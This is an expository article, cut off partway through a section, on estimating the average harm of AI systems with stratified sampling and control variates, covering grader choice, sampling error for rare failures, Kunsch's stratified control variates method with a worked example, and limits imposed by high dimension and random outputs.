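# Estimating the average harm of AI systems with stratified sampling and control variates

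## The quantity to estimate and what plain sampling gives

The average harm of an AI system is the harm of its responses, averaged over the inputs it receives in use. Nobody can compute this number exactly. A large chat service receives millions of different prompts, and it may answer the same prompt differently each time. An evaluator therefore takes a sample of inputs, grades the responses and estimates the average from the grades. This average is an integral, and two of the most common ways to estimate an integral with fewer evaluations than plain random sampling are stratified sampling and control variates. Stratified sampling divides the inputs into groups and samples each group separately. Control variates correct the estimate with an easily measured quantity whose average the evaluator already knows. How much either method helps depends on how harm varies across inputs and responses.

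Developers act on estimates of how much harm a model causes. Anthropic's recommendations in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) list three decisions that rest on safety evaluations: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it, and where to direct the next round of safety training. These evaluations measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be, rather than what the model is able to do. They cover requests for plainly harmful material as well as innocent requests that carry a high risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Anthropic acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on a particular set of tests. That score can differ considerably from an average over real use, so the quantity to be estimated must be defined first.

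### Harm scores, the harm function and expected harm

Write x for an input (a prompt, a conversation so far, a driving scene) and y for the system's response. The input distribution P gives the probability with which each x reaches the system. The harm score h(x, y) is a number for the harm of response y to input x, often 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one input can lead to many responses. Averaging the harm score over those responses while x stays fixed gives the harm function:

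H(x) = E[h(x, Y) | x]

E stands for the expected value, or long-run average. If a certain prompt draws a harmful answer one time in ten, then H(x) = 0.1 for that prompt. Expected harm is the average of the harm function over the input distribution:

μ = E[H(X)] = ∫ H(x) dP(x)

With 0/1 scores, μ is the failure rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the failure probability of language models on school mathematics as each problem's probability of a wrong answer, averaged over a distribution of problems.

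### What the evaluator has to fix first

The answer depends on four things that the formula does not specify: the unit, the source of the inputs, the severity scale and the grader.

The harm rate depends on whether the evaluator counts responses, conversations or users. Suppose every conversation on a chat service has ten responses and 0.1% of all responses are harmful. Then 1% of conversations contain a harmful response if no two fall in the same conversation, but only 0.1% do if all ten responses in each affected conversation are harmful. The share of users who ever meet a harmful response is a third number, and it grows the longer the evaluator follows them.

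The inputs may come from logged traffic, a benchmark, simulated users or people who are trying to break the system. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. In *New Report*, its summary of the work, NIST notes that some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Expected harm is also defined over a wider population, which must be the system's own traffic. Simulated inputs can stand in for that traffic, and OpenAI lists "deployment simulation" among its methods in *How we measure alignment* (2026). However, Anthropic, in a separate guidance document, calls simulated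 users useful but imperfect and asks evaluators to check them against real usage.

A 0/1 score gives an insulting reply and working instructions for a weapon the same value. A graded scale distinguishes them, but it makes the estimate much less precise.

The choice of grader can change the results. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) used two language models to sort responses to harmful prompts into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses that both graded, but the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was inconsistent on 32% of prompts by one judge's grades and 27.3% by the other's. Anthropic recommends calibrating automatic graders against human expert labels and reporting the agreement. Below, a label means a trusted score, usually from human review. The label defines the harm score, and an automatic judge only approximates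 it.

### A chat service and its costs

In a hypothetical chat service, 1 response in 1,000 is harmful. The evaluator does not know this rate and wants to estimate it. A judge, here a language model with a grading rubric, flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones.

The flag rate greatly overestimates the failure rate, even though the judge looks good. In a million responses, the judge flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The flag rate is therefore 1.089%, almost eleven times the true failure rate, and only about 8% of the flagged responses are harmful. The flags are still informative, since a flagged response is about 80 times as likely to be harmful as an average one.

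Inputs, responses, judge calls and labels each have their own cost. A prompt the service has already logged costs almost nothing, and so does its logged response if the evaluation concerns the model already in use. A new model has to generate fresh responses, which cost more when it reasons at length before answering. A judge call is one more model run. A human label takes minutes of a trained reviewer's time, and longer for medical or legal content. Suppose that, for the invented service, a response costs 1 cent, a judge call 1 cent and a label $2. A budget that buys 1,000 labels would then buy 200,000 judge calls. Some evaluators add a cheaper tier below the judge. OpenAI describes a method, LASER, that combines logistic classifiers, which are very cheap to run, with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating.

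### Plain sampling and its error

Plain sampling ignores the judge. The evaluator draws n inputs independently from the input distribution, takes one response to each, obtains a label for each response and averages the labels. The estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ, yᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased: over many repetitions of the whole procedure, its average is exactly μ. Any single run will miss by some amount, and the standard error gives the typical size of the miss. To find it, start from the variance of h, the average squared distance of a harm score from its mean. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n scores has variance n·Var(h). Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves Var(h)/n. The standard error is the square root:

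SE = √(Var(h)/n)

For 0/1 scores with failure rate p, Var(h) = p(1 − p). In a large sample, the estimate is within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time.

This derivation does not depend on the dimension of the inputs, meaning the number of coordinates needed to describe one. The error of plain sampling is therefore of order n^(−1/2) in any dimension, provided the variance is finite, which it always is on a bounded harm scale. This is the main strength of Monte Carlo methods, which estimate integrals by random sampling. *LeStrat-Net* (2024), a paper on machine learning for Monte Carlo simulation, points out that evaluating the function on a regular grid instead requires a number of points that grows exponentially with the dimension. Ten points per coordinate make 100 points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten, and a numerical representation of a prompt commonly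 has hundreds of coordinates.

But n^(−1/2) is slow. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and one more decimal digit takes a hundred times as many.

This slowness is a bigger problem when failures are rare, because the error that matters is the error relative to p. Dividing the standard error by p gives approximately 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of harmful responses in the sample. For the chat service, a relative standard error of 10% needs about 100 harmful responses, hence about 100,000 labels. After spending $200,000, the evaluator would typically report a rate of about 0.10%, with a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.12%. With 10,000 labels, the relative standard error is 32%. With 1,000 labels, there is a 37% chance of finding no harmful responses, in which case substituting the observed rate of zero for p wrongly gives a standard error of zero. Kim and colleagues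 do the same calculation for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and get ten million model runs.

Severity scores can increase the number of labels needed. Suppose the 1-in-1,000 harms score 1, and a severe harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses scores 100. Both contribute 0.001 to expected harm, but the severe harm contributes about 0.1 to the variance, while the mild ones contribute about 0.001. Estimating expected harm with a relative standard error of 10% then takes about 2.5 million labels.

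All of this assumes independent draws. An evaluator who draws whole conversations and labels every message in them has less information than the number of labels suggests, because harmful messages tend to cluster in the same conversations. Survey statisticians measure the resulting increase in variance with Kish's design effect, 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average number of messages per conversation and ρ is the correlation between scores within a conversation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies this formula in this setting. With n̄ = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times what the simple formula gives, so 100,000 labels give about as much information as 36,000 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, was three times the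 one calculated by assuming independence.

### Two ways to do better

In a plain random sample, the mix of inputs varies by chance. If medical questions are riskier than small talk and the sample contains too many of them, the estimate comes out too high. Stratified sampling removes this source of error. The evaluator divides the inputs into non-overlapping groups, or strata, and uses the logs to calculate each stratum's share of traffic. The evaluator then samples each stratum separately and weights the results by those shares. Some strata can be sampled more heavily than their traffic shares would dictate without biasing the estimate, because the weights still match the traffic. Differences between inputs within a stratum still cause sampling error.

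A control variate is an easily computed quantity that tends to rise and fall with the harm score. The judge's flag is the natural choice here. The evaluator runs the judge on a very large number of responses to estimate its average flag rate precisely, then compares that rate with the rate in the small labelled sample. If the sample has a higher flag rate, it probably also has a higher share of harmful responses, so the evaluator lowers the estimate. The judge flags eleven times too many responses, but this does not bias the estimate because the correction uses only the difference between two averages from the same judge. *Foundations of Monte Carlo methods and stochastic simulations* (2022) describes the general method as splitting a function into a part with a known integral and a remainder, and using random sampling only for the remainder.

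For smooth functions, stratified sampling and control variates can each make the error shrink faster than plain sampling's n^(−1/2) rate, as *Speeding up Monte Carlo Integration* (2023) recounts. *Linear Monte Carlo quadrature with optimal confidence intervals* (2023) combines the two in stratified control variates (SCV). A harm function may not be smooth enough to get these faster rates.

### Where the variance comes from

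The variance of the harm score has two sources, and they add:

Var(h) = Var(H) + E[Var(h | X)]

Var(H) measures how much the harm function varies across inputs. The second term measures how much the score varies between outputs for the same input, averaged over inputs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two terms data variance and prediction variance. For 0/1 scores, the second term equals the average of H(1 − H).

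Three versions of the chat service show how different the split can be. All have a failure rate of 0.1%.

| Prompts that can fail | Chance of harm on each | Var(H) | Output randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of prompts | 100% | 0.000999 | 0 |
| 1% of prompts | 10% | 0.000099 | 0.000900 |
| All prompts | 0.1% | 0 | 0.000999 |

The total is the same in every row, so plain sampling with one response per prompt has the same standard error in all three services and cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires at least two responses to some of the prompts. The chance that two independent responses to the same random prompt are both harmful is the average of H², and subtracting μ² from it gives Var(H).

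The outputs of real systems vary randomly on safety questions. Larsen tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different grades across the 20 runs. Changing the temperature caused some of this variation, but at a fixed temperature of 1.0, 13% to 24% of prompts still received different grades across the five seeds. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely word, 5% to 12% did, partly because of rounding in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent. These are small models facing openly harmful requests, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary traffic on a large service, but they do show that H(x) is not always 0 or 1.

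The variance can be split further. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds separate terms for the wording of the prompt and for its interactions with the temperature and the model. In a deployed service, users choose the wording, so the wording is part of x and its effect belongs in Var(H).

Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the outputs. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the average by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeated sampling is worthwhile when prompts are scarce, but it increases the error when labels are scarce. For the middle service in the table, 100,000 labels spread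 over 10,000 prompts with ten responses each give a relative standard error of about 14%, compared with 10% when each label goes to a new prompt. Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either, because the evaluator would be measuring a different system from the one people use. Miller shows that it can move the randomness into the differences between questions, where repeated sampling no longer helps, and that it can shift the average itself, in one constructed case from 2/3 to 3/4.

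Stratifying by input can reduce only Var(H). In the first service, separating the dangerous prompts from the rest would remove nearly all the error, but in the third, no grouping of prompts could help. A judge that reads only the prompt has the same limit. A judge that also reads the response can predict part of the output randomness too, so it can help in all three services.

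## How stratified control variates work on a smooth function

The gains from stratified control variates are easiest to see on a smooth function that can be evaluated without noise. Harm scores are different, because they are noisy and can jump between similar inputs. Suppose that each input is a point in the unit cube [0,1]^d, with d coordinates between 0 and 1, and that all points are equally likely. The average of a function f over the inputs is then its integral over the cube.

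### The algorithm

Robert Kunsch, a mathematician at RWTH Aachen, introduced SCV in *Linear Monte Carlo quadrature with optimal confidence intervals*. The user first chooses two whole numbers: m, the number of parts to cut each axis into, and s, the number of derivatives of f to use. The algorithm then has five steps.

1. Cut the cube into m^d equal cells.
2. In each cell, evaluate f at n₀ set points and find the polynomial g of degree below s that passes through those values. For s = 1 this is a constant, for s = 2 a straight line or flat plane, for s = 3 a quadratic.
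3. Integrate each polynomial exactly, which gives a first estimate of the average of f in that cell.
4. Draw n₀ random points in each cell, evaluate f there, and add the average of the remainder f − g to the first estimate.
5. Average the results over all cells.

As a formula, with aᵢ for the exact average of the polynomial in cell i and Xᵢⱼ for the random points, the estimate is

(1/m^d) Σᵢ [ aᵢ + (1/n₀) Σⱼ (f − gᵢ)(Xᵢⱼ) ]

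The cells are the strata, and the polynomials are the control variate. A bad polynomial fit makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the random points in step 4 correct the polynomials' error exactly, on average.

The number n₀ is the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree below s in d variables:

n₀ = C(s + d − 1, d)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each cell needs n₀ evaluations for the fit and n₀ for the correction, so the total cost is

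n = 2 · n₀ · m^d

Kunsch describes splitting the evaluations evenly between the two stages as the usual rule of thumb. With flat planes in two dimensions, n₀ = 3, so each cell needs six evaluations. With flat planes in ten dimensions, cutting each axis once produces 1,024 cells and requires 22,528 evaluations.

### Eight evaluations of x³

As an example, the function f(x) = x³ has a true average of 1/4 on the interval from 0 to 1. With s = 2 and m = 2, there are two cells, n₀ = 2, and the budget is eight evaluations.

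Plain sampling uses all eight evaluations at random points. The variance of x³ is the average of x⁶ minus the square of the mean, 1/4, which gives 1/7 − 1/16 = 0.0804. Dividing by eight gives a variance of 0.01004 for the estimate.

SCV first fits a line in each cell through the function's values at the cell's two ends. In the left cell the line rises from 0 to 1/8, so g(x) = x/4, with an average of 0.0625. In the right cell it rises from 1/8 to 1, so g(x) = 7x/4 − 3/4, with an average of 0.5625. Both lines use the value at 1/2, which needs to be computed only once. The lines alone give an estimate of 0.3125 for the integral, which is too high because x³ lies below each line between the ends of its cell.

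The random points correct this. Suppose they fall at 0.1 and 0.2 in the left cell and at 0.7 and 0.9 in the right. The remainders in the left cell are −0.024 and −0.042, which average −0.033. Those in the right cell are −0.132 and −0.096, which average −0.114. The corrected cell averages are 0.0295 and 0.4485, and their mean is 0.239.

That run misses by 0.011. To find the typical miss, start with the variance of the remainder inside each cell, which is 0.000214 on the left and 0.001776 on the right. Each cell averages two draws and has a weight of one half, so the variance of the estimate is

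¼ · (0.000214/2 + 0.001776/2) = 0.000249

The standard error is 0.016, compared with 0.100 for plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about 323 evaluations to do as well.

Either half of the method can also be used alone. The control variate alone uses the same two lines but draws its four random points from the whole interval. The remainder then has a variance of 0.001972, and dividing by four gives the variance of the estimate, 0.000493. Stratifying removes about half of this variance, the part caused by the difference in the average remainder between the cells (−0.031 on the left, −0.094 on the right).

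Stratification alone cuts the interval into eight cells and takes one random point in each, without fitting any lines. The average variance inside a cell is the mean of the squared function, 1/7, minus the average of the squared cell means, or 0.14286 − 0.14053 ≈ 0.00232. Dividing by eight gives the variance of the estimate, 0.000290.

| Method | Variance with 8 evaluations | Variance with 32 evaluations |
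|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.01004 | 0.00251 |
| Control variate alone | 0.000493 | 0.00000057 |
| Strata alone | 0.000290 | 0.0000046 |
| SCV | 0.000249 | 0.00000025 |

With eight evaluations, SCV is only slightly better than strata alone, which can use four times as many cells. Doubling the number of evaluations divides the variance by 2 for plain sampling, by about 8 for strata alone and by about 32 for SCV. The control variate alone improves as fast as SCV but has roughly twice the variance, so in this example the fast rate comes from the polynomials, and the strata reduce the variance only by a constant factor. The strata help more by making very bad runs rarer.

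### The error rate and its proof

The typical error of SCV is of order n^(−1/2−s/d). For x³, with s = 2 and d = 1, this is n^(−2.5), which is why doubling n divides the variance by about 32. With the same smoothness in ten dimensions, the error is of order n^(−0.7), not much better than the n^(−0.5) of plain sampling.

Kunsch proves something stronger than a typical error. Let δ be the permitted failure probability, for example 5% for a 95% confidence interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of SCV is at most

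C · n^(−s/d) · min{1, √(log(1/δ)/n)}

This holds if p is at least 2 and s is greater than d/p. Here p measures how evenly the roughness of f is spread. If p is infinite, the derivatives up to order s are bounded everywhere. If p = 2, they may be very large in places as long as their average square is finite. The condition s > d/p ensures that f is continuous, so it cannot have infinitely tall spikes. C depends on s, d, p and the size of the derivatives, but not on n or δ. No other method, however it uses randomness, can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

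The constant can be large in high dimensions. For functions with bounded derivatives, the best known upper bound for randomized methods contains the factor d^((s+1)/2), according to *Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration* (Novak, 2023). Nobody knows the smallest possible power of d.

The error bound grows with the square root of log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted failure probability, so requiring much higher confidence widens it only modestly. Reducing δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 doubles log(1/δ) and increases the bound by 41%. An evaluator who knew only the variance of the estimate would have to use Chebyshev's inequality, and the same reduction in δ would increase the bound tenfold.

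The proof has two steps, which are simplest when p is infinite. The first bounds the remainder in each cell. By Taylor's theorem, some polynomial of degree below s differs from a smooth function only by terms of order s, which are at most a constant times m^(−s) on a cell of side 1/m. For a straight line in one dimension, the difference is at most M/(8m²), where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. Every remainder that SCV samples therefore lies between −b and b, where b is proportional to m^(−s).

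The second step applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities. If N independent quantities all lie between −b and b, the probability that their average misses its expected value by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−Nε²/(2b²)). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = b · √(2 log(2/δ)/N)

SCV draws N = n/2 random points, and b is of order n^(−s/d) because the number of cells is proportional to n. Multiplying the two factors gives the rate in the theorem. When p is finite, the remainder can be much larger in some cells than in others, so Kunsch gives each cell its own bound and shows that the sum of the squared bounds stays small enough. The theorem's minimum includes a "1" because every remainder is small, so no set of draws can produce an error above order n^(−s/d).

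Hoeffding's inequality gives the right rate, but its interval can be very wide in a small sample. For x³ with eight evaluations, the largest remainders are 0.048 in the left cell and 0.141 in the right. Even an evaluator who knew these numbers exactly could only guarantee with 95% confidence that the error is below 0.14, which is nine times the actual standard error.

### Functions with spikes

If s is less than d/p, the function may have spikes of unlimited height, and the guarantee is weaker. In this case Kunsch shifts the interpolation points at random, so that no fixed spike can coincide with them on every run. For p of at least 2, the error bound still shrinks like n^(−1/2−s/d), but it grows like δ^(−(1/p−s/d)) as the permitted failure probability δ falls. With d = 4, s = 1 and p = 2, going from 1 failure in 100 to 1 in 10,000 multiplies the bound by 3.2, compared with 1.4 under the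 stronger guarantee.

A narrow spike in the function adds almost nothing to the integral, but a random point that lands on the spike gives an enormous value. SCV cannot discount this outlier because it is a linear method, which adds up function values with weights that do not depend on those values. Kunsch proves that every fixed linear method has this weakness.

A median can discount outliers. The median-of-means method splits the random points into k groups, averages each group and reports the median of the averages. A spike that spoils one group hardly moves the median. Kunsch and Rudolf (2018), in *Optimal confidence for Monte Carlo integration of smooth functions*, show that if a single run misses by more than ε with probability α < 1/2, the median of an odd number k of independent runs does so with probability at most

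½ · (4α(1 − α))^(k/2)

If one run in eight misses, the median of eleven runs misses at most about once in 190 attempts. The error bound again grows only with a power of log(1/δ), even for functions with spikes.

This protection has drawbacks. Each of the eleven groups gets only an eleventh of the budget. The user must also choose k to suit δ in advance (about 2·log₂(1/(2δ)) groups), whereas the same SCV estimate works for every confidence level. If the group averages are skewed, their median is also biased. *Robust high-dimensional integration using medians of coarsely scrambled Sobol' sequences* (2026) still applies medians to Sobol' sequences, which are points that cover the cube more evenly than independent draws. It shows that taking the median at most doubles the mean squared error of a single run, and it obtains high-probability bounds even for some functions with infinite variance.

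### A test with a steep corner

Kunsch compared three methods on the function c·exp(15x₁ − 5x₂) over the unit square, choosing c so that the integral equals 1. The function is smooth, but it reaches about 75 times its average in one corner. The three methods were SCV, an ordinary control variate with random points over the whole square, and the same control variate with a median of eleven group averages. All three approximated the function with the same planes (s = 2, n₀ = 3), so they differed only in how they estimated the remainder.

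In the first experiment, Kunsch ran each method 1,000 times at each grid size from m = 1 to m = 64 and recorded the worst error. In theory, the best worst-case rate is n^(−1) for deterministic methods, and the best rate for random ones is n^(−3/2). SCV's worst errors reached the faster rate earlier, while the ordinary control variate's worst errors shrank almost as slowly as a deterministic method's.

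The second experiment fixed m = 4 (16 cells and 96 evaluations) and ran each method 100,000 times. The true value of the integral is 1, and the ordinary control variate was off by more than 2.5 in roughly 2% of runs. The median version was off by that much in about 1% of runs, but it was strongly biased towards overestimating the integral. SCV was unbiased, and its errors clustered tightly around zero.

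The number of random points in the steep corner probably explains most of this. The ordinary control variate scatters 48 points over 16 cells, so the corner cell gets three on average but sometimes none. SCV always puts three there. The median version has only four points per group, and most groups miss the corner. Since the planes lie mostly above the function in the corner, a group that misses it also misses most of the downward correction.

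Kunsch chose this function to produce outliers, and it has only two dimensions. It illustrates well why strata help a control variate, but it does not show how large the benefit would be on a typical problem.

### Earlier and later methods

The rate n^(−1/2−s/d) is much older than SCV. Nikolai Bakhvalov proved in 1959 that it is the best possible for functions with s bounded derivatives, as Novak (2014) recounts in *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration*. A control variate alone can reach this rate if half the evaluations are used to approximate f and the other half to sample the remainder. Mathematicians often call this technique "separation of the main part".

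To prove that no method can do better, divide the cube into 2n cells and put a small bump in each, pointing either up or down. The limit on the derivatives keeps the bumps low, so each has an integral of order n^(−s/d−1). An algorithm with n evaluations can determine the direction of at most n bumps. If the other n all point the same way, their integrals add up to order n^(−s/d), and no deterministic method can guarantee a smaller error. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum is only about √n times the integral of a single bump. That gives n^(−1/2−s/d), the limit for random methods. Kunsch and Rudolf extended the argument to confidence levels. The √log(1/δ) in their theorem comes from the probability that most of the unseen bumps point the same way by chance, which occasionally happens.

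Stratification can reach the optimal rate without polynomials when s is small. *A modified Monte-Carlo quadrature* (Haber, 1966) uses one random point in each cell, which is optimal for s = 1. *A modified Monte-Carlo quadrature. II* (Haber, 1967) uses two points in each cell, placed symmetrically about its centre. The method is optimal for s = 2 because any linear trend raises the value at one point as much as it lowers the value at the other, so the trend cancels.

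On x³, this second method has a variance of 0.000016, about fifteen times smaller than that of SCV. It uses eight evaluations, a pair in each of four cells. Haber's pairs cancel the linear trend without using evaluations to fit it, so the same number of evaluations covers twice as many cells. SCV's advantage is that a single recipe works for every s, whereas *Stochastic quadrature formulas* (1969) gives equal-weight versions of Haber's constructions only for polynomials up to degree 3.

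The method most similar to SCV was published a year earlier, in *Higher-order Monte Carlo through cubic stratification* (Chopin and Gerber, 2022). It combines Haber's symmetric pairs with polynomial control variates and reaches the optimal typical error for any s. It estimates the derivatives of f from its values at the centres of neighbouring cells, so it needs only three evaluations per cell regardless of the polynomial's degree, while SCV needs 40 when s = 4 and d = 3. The method's error also never exceeds a constant times n^(−s/d).

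In 2018, Kunsch and Rudolf obtained the optimal dependence on δ by combining a control variate with median-of-means. They also showed that stratification alone suffices for functions of smoothness 1 when p is at least 2 and greater than d. This left open whether a linear method could do the same for smoother functions, and Kunsch later showed that SCV can. SCV still requires the user to choose s. An algorithm by Krieg and Novak adapts to any smoothness, but Novak concedes that it is hard to implement in higher dimensions and has a large error at moderate n.

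Methods built on a regular grid need the inputs to be uniform on a cube and the number of cells to be m^d. *Speeding up Monte Carlo Integration*, by Leluc, Portier and colleagues, proposes a method called control neighbours that has neither requirement. It starts from an ordinary random sample of any size and predicts the value of f at each point from the value at its nearest neighbour in the sample. It then takes the mean of the nearest-neighbour function over the whole input distribution and corrects it by the average prediction error. Computing that mean requires many additional draws, but no additional evaluations of f.

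Control neighbours can be applied after sampling, and to any distribution that puts enough probability near every possible input. Its typical error is of order n^(−1/2−s/d), but only for s up to 1, because a nearest-neighbour prediction is constant around each sample point and cannot capture the function's slope. Its high-probability bound has an extra power of log n. In tests on sine functions in two to four dimensions, with 10 to 10,000 evaluations, the error shrank at the predicted rate.

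Another remedy is to use the data to choose the strata. In *Adaptive stratified Monte Carlo using decision trees*, Chopin, Wang and Gerber (2025) use half of the function evaluations on a preliminary random sample. A decision tree then repeatedly halves each cell along whichever coordinate leaves the least variance within the two halves. The other half of the evaluations are used on one new random point in each final cell. In theory, coordinates that have no effect on f don't increase the error, since an ideal tree never splits along them. If f is linear and only k coordinates matter, the error of an ideal tree shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2−0.54/k), whatever the total dimension, but falls short of the optimal rate for k coordinates, n^(−1/2−1/k).

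The tree can also miss a coordinate that matters. Along a full cosine wave, for example, the left and right halves have the same average and the same variance. Halving the cell gains nothing, so the tree never splits there and the error keeps the plain n^(−1/2) rate. (Chopin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a full sine wave, but its two halves have different averages, so halving would help.)

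In their experiments, the tree did better than its theoretical rate suggests. On an exponential function of five variables, it beat Haber's first method, which has a faster theoretical rate. With 50 variables, the tree was still measurably better than plain sampling, while Haber's method would need at least 2^50 evaluations. The exponential function suits the tree because each variable matters less than the one before. The tree also beat plain sampling on a statistical model of German credit data with 5 to 20 variables.

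Adding a control variate to well-chosen strata does not always help. *Slice Monte Carlo Integration* (2026) forms strata by ranking points with a stand-in for the target function that takes little compute, then also tries the stand-in as a control variate inside each stratum. One target evaluation per stratum was enough when the stand-in matched the target exactly, but otherwise the control variate often made little difference. The stand-in only has to rank points roughly correctly to form good strata, but it has to follow the target closely from point to point to work as a control variate within them. In SCV, the smoothness of f guarantees that the polynomials follow it this closely.

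## Testing whether a harm function meets the conditions

The error of SCV falls at the fast rate only if the harm function is smooth, has few coordinates, and returns the same value each time it is evaluated on the same input. A harm function may have hundreds of coordinates, and the scores that an evaluator observes are partly random. The function may also jump between similar inputs, take words instead of numbers as its input, or have no upper limit. The evaluator can calculate how much each of these problems limits the possible gain, and can often measure it with a few hundred extra labels.

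### Dimension

For a smooth function, SCV's error is roughly n^(−s/d) times that of plain sampling. With s = 2 and a million evaluations, this factor is 0.063 in ten dimensions, so the error is about 16 times smaller. In 768 dimensions, a common size for the numerical representation of a text, the factor is 0.965, so the error is only 3.5% smaller.

These figures ignore the constants in the error bound, and the grid itself sets a tighter limit. Cutting each of 768 axes into two parts makes 2^768 cells, a number with 232 digits. Even in ten dimensions, a million evaluations are enough for only two parts per axis when SCV fits planes, because three parts would take 1.3 million. In 15 or more dimensions, even two parts per axis take more than a million.

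However, the rate is for the worst function that meets the smoothness condition. Owen (2026) points out in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* that in Bakhvalov's lower bound for fixed sample points, an adversary chooses the function after seeing the points. A function not chosen this way may depend mainly on a few coordinates, or on many coordinates that act separately.

Statisticians make this idea precise with the ANOVA decomposition, which splits a function of independent inputs into a constant, one piece for each coordinate, one for each pair of coordinates, and so on. The variances of the pieces add up to the variance of the function. If the pieces with at most r coordinates account for 99% of the variance, the function has effective dimension r. Owen recounts that in 1995 evenly spread points worked very well on some financial valuation problems with 360 coordinates. Researchers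 later found a similar function in which the single-coordinate pieces made up 99.96% of the variance, and in a more difficult case they still made up about 94%.

The number of coordinates alone is therefore a poor guide to how much scrambled Sobol' points will reduce the variance. Owen tried them on five engineering formulas with 6 to 10 inputs each, using about 10,000 evaluations per formula. The variance fell by a factor of two million for an electrical circuit but only 3.4 for a robot arm. Owen adds that such results are usually explained in hindsight, because nobody can reliably tell from a formula which pieces dominate.

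An evaluator can measure something closely related, the mean dimension, which is the average number of coordinates in a piece, weighted by variance:

ν = E[ Σⱼ (H(X) − H(X₍ⱼ₎))² ] / (2 · Var(H))

Here X₍ⱼ₎ is the input X with coordinate j redrawn and the other coordinates unchanged. The evaluator draws an input, redraws one coordinate at a time and records how much the harm function changes. A result of 1 means the coordinates act separately. A large result means most of the variance comes from combinations of many coordinates, which a grid cannot resolve.

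Random outputs complicate the test because two scores can differ even when the input is the same. If the evaluator uses single scores in place of H, half of the expected sum grows by d times the average output variance. The evaluator can estimate that variance by scoring repeated responses to the same inputs, then subtract d times the estimate. With hundreds of coordinates, this correction can easily be much larger than the quantity of interest.

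The test also needs coordinates that vary independently. A driving simulator meets this condition if it draws the weather, the speed and the position of a pedestrian separately, and so does a prompt template whose blanks get independent values. The coordinates of a text embedding (the list of numbers that represents a text) don't meet it because they depend on one another, and changing one alone usually gives a list that no text would produce.

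Jumps in a function can sharply raise its mean dimension. *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions* (Hoyt and Owen, 2019) studies functions of a weighted sum of d independent normal variables, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. If the function has no jumps and its slope never exceeds C, the mean dimension is at most C² divided by the function's variance, however large d is. For the function that equals the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, this upper bound is 2.9. If the function jumps, the mean dimension can grow in proportion to √d.

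Suppose a system fails whenever the sum of 768 equally weighted factors exceeds a threshold. The mean dimension is about 25 if the system fails half the time and about 53 if it fails once in 1,000 times. A grid on the 768 factors would be useless in both cases, but an evaluator who knew the weights could stratify on the sum, which is a single number, and remove nearly all the error. A high mean dimension may therefore mean only that the evaluator has chosen the wrong coordinates.

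### Random outputs

An evaluator observes single harm scores, which scatter around H(x). Blanchet, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When can Regression-Adjusted Control Variates Help?*, worked out how such noise limits control variates. They gave the noise in each observation a standard deviation of n^(−γ), so that γ sets how quickly single observations become more precise as the sample grows. For functions of smoothness s, no method can guarantee an expected error below the order of

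n^(max{−1/2 − γ, −1/2 − s/d})

A chatbot's answers do not become less random as the evaluator collects more labels, so γ = 0. The estimation error can then shrink no faster than n^(−1/2), the rate of plain sampling.

The theorem assumes normally distributed noise, which 0/1 scores do not have. The same limit still applies to the version of the chat service in which every prompt fails 0.1% of the time. No choice of prompts improves on plain sampling there, even though the harm function is constant and therefore perfectly smooth.

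Control variates can still reduce the error by a constant factor. Blanchet and colleagues show that, for s below 1, a control variate built from nearest neighbours reaches the limit in the formula. When the noise is large, this control variate removes the error due to variation in the function and leaves only the error due to noise.

The size of this constant factor depends on how reliably the worst inputs fail. Suppose that no input fails with probability above q. Then H² is at most qH at every input, and

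Var(H) = E[H²] − μ² ≤ qμ − μ² = μ(q − μ)

The total variance of a 0/1 score is μ(1 − μ). Dividing the bound on Var(H) by this total shows that Var(H) makes up at most (q − μ)/(1 − μ) of the variance, which is never more than q. Strata and control variates based on the prompt can remove only Var(H), so they remove at most a share q of the variance if each stratum receives labels in proportion to its traffic (proportional sampling) and each prompt gets one response.

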